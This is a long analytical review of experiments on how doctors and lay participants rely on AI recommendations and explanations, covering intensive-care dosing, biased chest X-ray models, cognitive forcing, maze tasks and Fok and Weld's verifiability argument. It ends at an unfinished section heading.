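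The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and gives everyone in a group the same advice. Its explanation listed the five features on which the patient came closest to the group's average. The list could therefore show a doctor why the AI put the patient in that group, but not why the dose was suitable for the group. Several doctors commented that the listed features didn't seem to make physiological sense. Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

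This experiment shows that a feature list doesn't always make advice more persuasive. It can't show whether the list helped doctors reject bad doses, because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients and the researchers didn't label any of the AI's doses as wrong. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may have moved most doctors as far as they were willing to go, so that an explanation couldn't have moved them further.

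### Watching what doctors look at

The same group then tested unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of 38 doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of them looked, since the tracking glasses didn't work for the rest.

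Each doctor saw six patients and prescribed a dose for each before seeing the AI's recommendation, which appeared on a large screen with four explanations around it. The researchers wrote all six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors could then revise their dose, and afterward they said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it to the patient.

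The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In the abstract, Festor and colleagues give the first figure as 92% because they include doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, but they leave those doctors out of the 29%. With those requests left out of both figures, doctors let through 71% of safe recommendations and 17% of unsafe ones, a gap of 54 points. They told good advice from bad far better than the car buyers, whose gaps were 12 or 13 points, but the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme.

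The explanations don't seem to have helped doctors spot the unsafe recommendations. Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe (962 times on average, against 704). But they looked at a typical explanation 94 times in the unsafe cases and 75 times in the safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance with so few doctors. They didn't look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often either. Most doctors seem to have recognised an extreme dose as soon as they saw it, without needing to check the reasons.

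The explanations had little chance to help because, for each patient, doctors saw the same four whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so nothing in them could reveal the danger. The study also had no group without explanations. It shows that doctors can reject flagrantly bad advice while paying little extra attention to the reasons for it. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few doctors to rule out a difference in attention, and that testing explanations properly would have taken six groups, with good, poor and absent explanations for both safe and unsafe advice.

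They also describe an earlier experiment outside medicine in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, good or poor. A placebo is meant to detect this pattern, but Jacobs and colleagues found no sign of it among psychiatrists.

### Biased models and visibly bad reasons

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, the largest of these medical experiments, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the hope that wrong answers would come with reasons that looked wrong. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed cases of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

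The clinicians first assessed two patients without help and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six patients with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with all six predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The explanations marked the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used, so clinicians could see evidence of the error on the screen. One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that its explanation highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis,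 in patients over 80.

| Change in accuracy from the unaided 73.0% | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When the model was biased, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval rules out an improvement of 11.3 points, which would have fully offset the harm, but the explanations could have offset more than half of it.

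The result also falls well short of showing that explanations made people accept more wrong answers. If explanations had simply made clinicians more likely to agree with the model, accuracy should have risen with the standard model and fallen further with the biased one. Instead, accuracy was higher with explanations for both models, by 1.5 and 2.3 points, though neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

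Most clinicians evidently did not reject the diagnosis even when the bad reasons for it were visible. According to the medical news service MDedge, the biased models lowered accuracy mainly by reducing specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. The explanations did little to prevent these false diagnoses. Clinicians with no experience of such images may not have recognized a highlighted patch of fat as a mistake. The researchers noted that other kinds of clinicians might have understood the explanations better.

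### What the 2026 reviews conclude

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI. Thirteen of the studies measured whether explanations changed performance. Five found that performance improved, six (including the study by Jabbour and colleagues) found no effect, and two found that performance got worse.

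This count doesn't clearly show how explanations affect responses to wrong advice, because the studies it includes tested different things. One of the five improvements comes from Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. All the AI's advice in that study was correct, so the result cannot show whether the explanations would have helped anyone catch an error.

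Jackson and colleagues also cite three studies as showing that explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often than they would have without explanations. One of them, the antidepressant study, didn't find this. Its significant result came from a comparison with unaided decisions, and it measured the quality of the chosen drug, not acceptance of the advice. That leaves two of the three to support the review's broader warning that explanations can raise trust in wrong recommendations. The review also cites two studies in which explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, as explanations were supposed to do.

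The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* judged only eight studies, about a sixth of those it covered, to be at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the regions that had influenced the prediction. Almost all of the gain came from the prediction, and the additional 0.8 points with the map weren't statistically significant.

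*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* presents explainability mostly as a way to win the trust clinicians need before they will adopt the technology. Jackson and colleagues argue that more trust is the wrong goal, because it also makes clinicians more likely to follow bad advice. They want clinicians to trust only the recommendations that deserve it, and they advise researchers to record what clinicians believe about the AI, what they do with its advice and how well they perform. Only five of the 45 studies measured all three, and only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

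Clinicians can accept AI recommendations even when they trust them less. In a small experiment from October 2026, reported in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject 21 recommendations each, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants rated the wrong recommendations about three-quarters of a point less trustworthy on a seven-point scale. They still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%), along with 84% of the right ones, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been correct.

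## Meal choices: making people think before they see the advice

An explanation can reveal a mistake only to someone who reads it, and the intensive care doctors gave the explanations little extra attention when the dose was dangerous. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely work through each explanation, because careful analysis takes effort and they mostly rely on quick, habitual judgment. They suggest that people instead form a general view of how competent the AI is and follow it on that basis. An explanation may then raise acceptance simply because an AI that gives reasons looks competent, whatever the reasons are.

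If people don't read explanations, better ones won't help much until something makes people read them. Medicine uses techniques called cognitive forcing functions to interrupt a quick judgment at the moment of decision, such as using a checklist or asking a doctor to rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues built three such interruptions into a decision aid for choosing healthier meals.

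### The task and the six conditions

The analysis covers 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each photograph of a meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten, so random guessing would identify the ingredient to remove 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

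A simulated AI identified the correct ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing the ingredient with the next most, which contained few. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible substitutes, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. The figures for the substitutes did not reveal the mistake, but anyone could catch it by comparing the list of recognised ingredients with the photograph. If the AI had missed the rice in a bowl of curry, for instance, rice would not be on that list.

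The six conditions were:

- No AI, with only the photograph and the two lists of choices.
- The recommendation and explanation together, as soon as the meal appeared.
- The same display, plus the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure.
- Advice on demand, where the recommendation and explanation appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- Advice after a first decision, which the person could then change.
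- Advice after a 30-second wait, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Each person worked under two conditions and made 12 scored decisions in each. Three of the 12 recommendations were wrong. Some of the conditions were exploratory designs that the paper leaves out.

Buçinca and colleagues combine the two displays that showed advice immediately and compare them with the three forcing designs as a group, without giving results for each condition. They found no significant differences between the conditions within either group, but the experiment was too small to tell us much about such differences, with 663 decisions about wrong recommendations across the five conditions with an AI, or about 130 each.

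| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the wrong recommendation | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time, while people who saw the explained advice immediately found it 8% of the time. The evidence of the error was on the screen, which fits the idea that most people weren't checking it. The forcing designs cut overreliance from 64% to 48% (p = .003), but people using them still did much worse on these meals than people working alone.

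Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would raise team accuracy, but they report that it hardly changed. Both groups also scored well below the AI's own accuracy of 75%.

### Better discrimination, or less agreement?

Overreliance could have dropped because people got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or just because they agreed with the AI less. To tell which, we need to know how often they accepted right recommendations. The paper doesn't report this, but nine of the 12 recommendations were right, so we can calculate it from the accuracy on all meals and the accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong.

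| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, advice at once | 72% | 64% | 8 points |
| Ingredient to remove, with forcing | 67% | 48% | 19 points |
| Both choices, advice at once | 46% | 30% | 16 points |
| Both choices, with forcing | 41% | 26% | 15 points |

When people chose which ingredient to remove, forcing lowered their acceptance of right recommendations by about 5 points and of wrong ones by 16, so they were better at telling the two apart. Accuracy stayed flat because right recommendations far outnumbered wrong ones, as in the earlier experiments.

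People in the forcing conditions followed the AI more when it was right, rather than simply ignoring it on some meals. If they had decided alone on a random 46% of meals and otherwise behaved like people who saw the advice at once, they would have found the right ingredient in 27% of the meals the AI got wrong, as they did, but in only about 57% of the meals it got right. They actually found it in 67% of those meals.

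The improvement disappears when both the ingredient and the substitute are counted. Forcing then lowered acceptance of right and wrong recommendations by about the same amount, and the drop in overreliance was not significant. However, many people accepted the AI's ingredient and then picked a different substitute, so this measure mixes catching errors with choosing among substitutes. The ingredient choice is the fairer test because the AI made its mistakes there. Even for that choice, the evidence is only suggestive, because Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether the gap between acceptance of right and wrong recommendations had changed.

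### Who benefited, and what they thought of it

Need for cognition is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the median score. They conclude that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more than those with a low one.

The tables only partly support this. On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correctly identified ingredients by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. For both choices together, the rise was significant in the first group (2% to 11%) but not in the second (3% to 6%). The paper reports no direct test of whether the two groups differed.

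The acceptance rates are somewhat stronger evidence. By the same calculation as before, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong recommendations grew from 8 to 24 points among people who enjoy thinking, and from 7 to 13 points among the others. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to the paper, the failure was most marked among people with a low need for cognition.

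People who enjoy thinking accepted 77% of the wrong recommendations when they saw explained advice immediately, compared with 50% for other participants. But the other participants often chose an ingredient that was neither the AI's recommendation nor the correct answer, so their lower overreliance doesn't mean they were better at spotting errors.

The paper's abstract also describes a trade-off, with people giving the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.91 for immediate advice and 3.72 for forcing, and average preference was 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant, though people found the forcing designs more complex. The claim therefore depends mostly on the finding that people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. That correlation could arise because some people are more trusting whichever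 design they use.

The trade-off is clearer among people who enjoy thinking, who trusted the forcing designs significantly less and liked them less. Other people's ratings didn't change significantly. A product team that acted on feedback from its most engaged users might therefore remove the feature that was helping them.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the interruptions for decisions where they are likely to matter. In a similar experiment, reported in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forcing participants to pause when their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did neither.

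### What the explanation added

All five conditions with an AI included an explanation, so the experiment compares ways of presenting explained advice but can't show whether the explanations raised or lowered overreliance.

This also leaves it unclear why forcing worked. Perhaps people who had to stop and think then read the list of ingredients and noticed what was missing. Or they may have come up with their own answer first and compared it with the AI's, which they could have done without any explanation. To tell these apart, a study would need to test forcing with and without explanations.

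An earlier experiment from the same research group did have a recommendation-only condition. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain percentage. The 18 people who worked alone were right 46% of the time. The 19 who saw the recommendations of a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time were right 68% of the time, and the 65 who saw the recommendations with explanations were right 74% of the time.

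The 6-point gain from explanations depends on 19 people. The test behind its p-value of .02 treats 2,016 decisions as independent when only 84 people made them, so it overstates how certain the gain is. Buçinca and colleagues say they repeated the experiment and the same main results were significant. They don't report how often the 19 people accepted wrong recommendations, so even here we can't tell how explanations affected overreliance.

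### Ratings and proxy tasks

The 2020 study is more informative about how to choose between two explanations. One showed four photographs of meals the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone in the explanation group used both.

| Real decisions about fat content | Photographs of similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 78% | 81% |
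| Wrong recommendations accepted | 37% | 52% |
| Share who trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

Most participants trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients, even though they accepted far fewer wrong recommendations with the photographs.

A separate group of 183 people did a proxy task, which researchers often use to test whether people understand a model. Participants saw the explanation and the true fat content, and had to predict what the AI would decide. They predicted equally well with either explanation (64%), so the proxy task did not reveal the 15-point difference in overreliance.

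The ratings also reversed. After the proxy task, 62% preferred the photographs, which were the better design for real decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study its explanations, while someone deciding about a meal can skip them. Among 11 people who made the real decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may itself be a forcing function, so researchers who use it to study how people treat explanations could change the behaviour they want to observe.

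### Later tests of forcing

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists cognitive forcing among the interventions with a positive influence. Later experiments have had more mixed results.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested different ways of presenting advice from the language model GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing the advice, so even the comparison group was equivalent to the meal study's condition in which advice followed a first decision. That group saw an answer and a supporting argument. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information, and a third saw the answer and argument with uncertain words highlighted. A fourth group saw an argument that never stated the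 answer, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

The LSAT advice was right about half the time. The rates below count only cases where a person's first answer differed from the model's.

| LSAT questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and argument | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
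| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Bo and colleagues conclude that the interventions reduce overreliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. On these questions, the gap between how often people accepted good and bad advice widened with all three interventions, but there are too few data to tell a real improvement from noise. Each group saw wrong advice only about 100 times, always on the same two questions. The ratio of the two acceptance rates improved significantly with the disclaimer (p = .04), but this was the only significant result among 12 tests of that ratio across the two tasks, so it may well be due to chance.

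The bean jars are a clearer case of people simply using the advice less. When the model left out the last step of its calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. People often didn't bother to do the last step themselves, whether or not the answer would have helped them.

Making people decide before they see the AI's advice can look more effective than it is if reliance is measured only where the person and the AI disagree. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition, people saw the AI's prediction alongside the photographs. In another, they decided first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them. Overreliance on advice that people saw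 fell from 2.1% to 0.9% of all decisions. But in another 1.9% of decisions, people had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared and the error stood. In total, people agreed with the AI's errors more often when they decided first. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. In a separate experiment, letting people request advice didn't raise accuracy either.

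The best evidence that deciding first can help people tell right advice from wrong comes from Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations were wrong by an expert panel's standard. People who saw the recommendation first copied 46.8% of the wrong ones in full, while people who decided first copied 25.8%. Both groups followed right recommendations about equally often (66.2% and 65.2%), so deciding first doubled the gap between following right and wrong recommendations, from about 19 to 39 points. However, the confidence interval for right recommendations is wide enough that deciding first could still make people noticeably less likely to follow them.

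Deciding before seeing the advice raised accuracy by about 16 points when the recommendation was wrong and lowered it by 1 point when it was right. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so overall accuracy rose by almost 8 points. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, the gain would be less than 1 point, and they would still have to answer every question before seeing the advice.

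## Mazes: when explanations reduced overreliance

Most people in the meal experiment accepted wrong recommendations even though the screen showed evidence that they were wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that people always respond to explanations this way, since people often overrule automated suggestions, for instance when a voice assistant mishears them. The researchers propose that people decide, often without noticing, whether checking is worth the effort, and that most experiments were set up so that it wasn't. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, which are the main evidence that an explanation can reduce overreliance without anything forcing people to think.

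### When checking is worth the effort

In this account, a person who receives an AI's recommendation can accept it with almost no effort, solve the task alone, or check the AI's answer. People weigh the benefit of each option against the effort it takes, so they check when checking is easy compared with solving and being right matters enough to them. An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier explanations, such as the written arguments about law-school questions, hardly did so.

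They describe this in words, but an invented example makes the predictions clearer. Suppose that a right answer is worth 10 points to someone, that effort subtracts points, and that the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every AI answer earns 8 points on average. Solving the problem alone earns 10 points minus the effort, so it is better only if the effort subtracts less than 2 points.

If the AI adds an explanation that takes half a point of effort to check and always reveals an error, the person can check every time and solve the problem only in the one case in five where the AI is wrong. This beats accepting everything as long as solving takes less than 7.5 points of effort. The explanation makes no difference to overreliance on problems that take less than 2 points, because people would have solved those anyway. On problems that take between 2 and 7.5 points, it leads people to check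 answers they would otherwise have accepted.

If an explanation takes 2 points or more to check, it is never worth reading, and people behave as though it weren't there. Making a right answer more valuable raises both limits. So the account predicts that explanations will help on hard problems but not easy ones, that hard-to-read explanations won't help, and that paying people more for accuracy will reduce overreliance.

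In the same example, if the AI is right 95% of the time, accepting every answer earns 9.5 points, and even the half-point check no longer improves the score. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy at 75% to 80% throughout, so their experiments don't test this.

### The task

The researchers chose mazes because they could make a maze harder without requiring special knowledge. Participants had to say which of four possible exits each maze's starting point led to. Someone guessing at random among four options would agree with a wrong recommendation only 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a task with two choices.

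The mazes were 10 (easy), 25 (medium) or 50 (hard) squares along each side. Six people tried them beforehand without help. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and dropped any medium or hard maze that all six solved. In pilot studies, people were right 83.5% of the time across the three sizes, so the researchers made the simulated AI right 80% of the time to be about as accurate as people.

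The main form of explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit. This was the true route if the recommendation was right, but if the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the error.

Participants practised alone and then with the AI, learning after each practice maze whether their answer was right. They got no feedback in the main part. The researchers avoided anything that might affect trust, so they gave the AI no name, called its answers suggestions and didn't say how accurate it was. In pilot studies, even a progress bar or a count of the remaining questions had changed the results, which suggests that small changes can easily affect whether people check the AI's answers or just accept them.

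### Maze size and the form of the path

In the first study, 170 people saw only the AI's recommendation and another 170 also saw the highlighted path. Half of each group worked on 30 easy and medium mazes, six of them with wrong recommendations, and the other half worked on 15 hard mazes, three of them with wrong recommendations.

The paper's tables give estimates from a statistical model instead of acceptance rates. The estimates make sense only if they are differences in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, so the table below converts them into odds ratios. The odds are the number of wrong recommendations people accept for each one they reject. For example, accepting 60% of wrong recommendations means odds of 1.5. If a highlighted path divided those odds by 5.7, acceptance would fall to about 21%.

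| Mazes | Comparison | How many times higher the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No explanation against highlighted path | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium | No explanation against highlighted path | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Hard | No explanation against highlighted path | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Medium | Written path against highlighted path | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
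| Hard | Written path against highlighted path | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |

On hard mazes, highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance. In an unplanned analysis, they also raised accuracy on these mazes. Because the AI was usually right, the higher accuracy makes it unlikely that the paths simply made people suspicious of it.

The results for smaller mazes are less clear than the paper suggests. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighted paths would have no effect on overreliance on easy mazes and would reduce it on medium ones. They report that the first prediction was confirmed and the second was not, but in both cases the only evidence is an interval that includes no effect. On easy mazes, the interval ranges from an almost ninefold decrease in the odds of overreliance to a fivefold increase, so the study can't establish that the highlighted paths made no difference. On medium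 mazes, the estimate is in the direction of a reduction, and a large one is still possible.

The estimated benefit grows with maze size, as the account predicts. However, the three intervals overlap, and the researchers report no direct test of whether the benefit was larger on hard mazes than on easy ones. There was also little overreliance to reduce on the easy mazes. Without an explanation, the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 50 times higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. If people had accepted half of the wrong recommendations on medium mazes, they would have accepted around 2% on easy ones.

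The second study gave another 170 people the same paths written out as directions, such as "left, up, right, up". A reader had to trace these onto the maze step by step. On both medium and hard mazes, people who saw the highlighted paths accepted wrong recommendations much less often than people who saw the written ones. The written paths did no better than showing no explanation.

On hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were almost identical with a written path and with no explanation, which counts against the claim that explanations persuade people just by being there. Most people probably ignored the directions. The comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the written-path group later and compared it with groups from the first study, instead of assigning everyone at random at the same time.

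### Making the error impossible to miss

The third study tested whether some overreliance would remain no matter how obvious the AI's mistakes were. It used only hard mazes and added two displays. In one, the highlighted path stopped when it reached a wall that the AI had crossed. In the other, the path continued but turned blue after the wall.

Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong recommendation, but the group had only 15 people, each of whom saw three wrong recommendations. The result is compatible with up to about 18% of similar participants accepting at least one. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and say it needs more participants.

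The blue path is also a strange kind of explanation, because a system that could tell where its path became illegal could search again instead of recommending the exit. Participants might have learned during practice that blue meant wrong, and then rejected those answers without looking at the maze. The result is still useful as a limiting case, because it shows that these participants accepted wrong answers when they didn't know the answers were wrong, but were willing to reject the AI's answer when they did.

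People who saw the path that stopped at the wall accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw no explanation or a written path. The group had 16 people, too few to tell whether its results differed from those for the ordinary highlighted path.

### Paying for right answers

In the first three studies, participants received $4 however well they did, so they lost no money by accepting every AI answer. Some found the mazes enjoyable, which may partly explain why they checked at all. In the fourth study, 114 people working on hard mazes earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other, in random order. At the higher rate, eight correct answers would double a participant's basic pay.

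The odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 2.5 times higher at the lower pay rate. The study also repeated the comparison between highlighted paths and no explanation, and again found less overreliance with the paths, this time by a factor of about 12. This replication is the best reason to believe the result for hard mazes. Making the answer easier to check therefore reduced overreliance more than raising pay fiftyfold did. However, the size of the pay effect may depend on people seeing both rates, because the contrast could have made the lower one seem not worth the effort.

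### What people would give up for an explanation

A weakness of the cost-benefit account is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. When highlighted paths didn't clearly help on medium mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that the mazes weren't hard enough. To explain the results of Bansal and colleagues, they similarly suggested that the reviews were too easy and the written arguments about law-school questions too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but nobody had measured the costs beforehand.

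The fifth study tried to measure how much 76 people valued an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for completing a maze with only the AI's recommendation, or fewer credits for completing it with an explanation as well. The first offer for the maze with an explanation was 50 credits. If someone accepted, the next offer fell to 25, and if they refused, it rose to 75. After five choices, the offer had settled near the point where the person had no preference, and the study took the credits they were willing to give up as the explanation's value to them.

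People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes, but the differences were in the predicted direction. So people valued the explanations that took less effort to use. In earlier studies, by contrast, psychiatrists' and review readers' ratings of explanations had little to do with how well the explanations worked.

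This still doesn't show that people valued the highlighted paths as help in catching mistakes. The paths save time even if the AI is always right, and participants placed a higher value on the paths for medium mazes, where the first study had found no clear reduction in overreliance.

### Why a maze is a special case

An explanation for a maze can prove that the answer is right. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct, and a person can check this step by step without knowing anything about the AI. Highlighting a word in a beer review can't prove the AI's answer, because the AI may be right to highlight the word and still misjudge the review.

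The experiment also always paired right recommendations with valid paths and wrong ones with paths through walls. Real systems sometimes reach a right answer through bad reasoning, or give a wrong answer with no obvious flaw in the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations and suspect that worse ones would reduce overreliance less.

Before the mazes, the researchers had registered plans for two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia articles, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The hard version used five paragraphs instead of one. The researchers saw no sign of a large effect, stopped early with far fewer participants than planned, and don't report the results. They think five paragraphs weren't hard enough, because people could skim for the relevant words. At least 7 of 17 participants in the hard version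 of one study and 17 of 57 in the other said they had done something like this, which fits that account. But the researchers found their effect only after moving to a task that suited it. The mazes show that explanations can reduce overreliance, as the paper's title claims, but give little idea of how often they will.

### Fok and Weld's argument

Generalizing from the maze result, Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the recommendation is correct. It doesn't matter much whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the AI reached its answer. For example, the simulated AI in the maze study never searched for a route, but its paths were still useful.

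They compare mazes with a class of computer science problems whose solutions can take an enormous amount of work to find but are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may mean trying a huge number of combinations, but anyone can check one by looking at each connection once. Similarly, solving a maze may require exploring many dead ends, while checking a path takes only as long as following it.

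The same format of explanation can make one answer easy to check and leave another hard to check. An AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. A reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Another AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights a line about how the special effects wowed the writer. The line is in the review, but the review later calls the film terrible, and a reader can find this out only by reading to the end.

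Fok and Weld describe two ways in which explanations that merely show the AI's reasons can fail. The reasons may be plausible even though the answer is wrong, as in the film review, or bad even though the answer is right, so that a careful reader rejects a correct recommendation. A reader who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose a fatal flaw, such as an AI diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but they think such obvious flaws are rare. And in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, doctors who saw X-ray highlights often accepted a wrong diagnosis even when the highlights were on the wrong part of the image.

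Their evidence is a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of the tasks, including the mazes, and they credit all five with complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the 24 tasks where they judge that the explanations did not allow verification, 21 did not produce complementary performance. The other three did, but they also did so when people saw only a recommendation and a confidence score.

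The match looks perfect, which is a reason for some suspicion. Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they give each task a yes or no, though they say elsewhere that verification is a matter of degree. Many of the failures come from studies in which the AI was much more accurate than people, so the team would have struggled to beat it with any explanation. For hard mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues compare accuracy only between people with and without explanations, so that comparison doesn't test whether the team beat the AI.

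Older research on groups of people supports the argument. Psychologists found that a group can solve a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which players move a stack of discs between pegs, if just one member has the right answer and can demonstrate it to the others. On questions of judgment, such as whether to approve a loan, it may be impossible to demonstrate that an answer is right. Fok and Weld suggest that AI explanations face the same limit, and that none will make a recommendation on such a question easy to verify.

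### One maze and one LSAT question

Suppose the AI recommends the third exit of a hard maze and highlights a path to it. The person can follow the path from the start, checking only whether it crosses a wall, and ignore the rest of the 2,500 squares. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI's answer is correct.

If the line hits a wall, the AI's route is illegal, but another route to the same exit might exist. Fok and Weld therefore call the maze only one-sidedly verifiable. In the experiment, an illegal path always meant a wrong exit, so participants could safely reject that exit. They then had to search a large maze to choose among the other three exits, and the explanation didn't make that search easier.

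Now suppose an LSAT-style question asks for the flaw in the following argument. Every restaurant that passed the city's inspection last month displays a green sticker. Marco's displays a green sticker, so it must have passed. The correct answer is that a restaurant might display a green sticker for some other reason. The AI instead recommends the answer that some restaurants may have passed without displaying a sticker. It argues that the conclusion depends on a link between stickers and inspections, so any restaurant that breaks the link undermines the conclusion.

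Each part of that argument sounds reasonable. To see the mistake, a reader has to return to the passage, notice that it only rules out restaurants that passed without a sticker, and work out that the argument needs every restaurant with a sticker to have passed. By then, the reader has nearly answered the question. Checking the explanation takes about as much effort as solving the question, so it can make sense to do either or neither, but the explanation is rarely a useful shortcut.

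It might help more to quote the sentence in the passage that each answer depends on or conflicts with, so that the reader has something definite to compare. Fok and Weld make a similar suggestion about a harder maze, where the question is which of three exits is closest. They conjecture that showing a path to the recommended exit would not help much, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. The three paths would let a person compare their lengths, but not confirm that each is the shortest available, so the person would still have to trust the AI for part of the answer.

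### Objections and later tests

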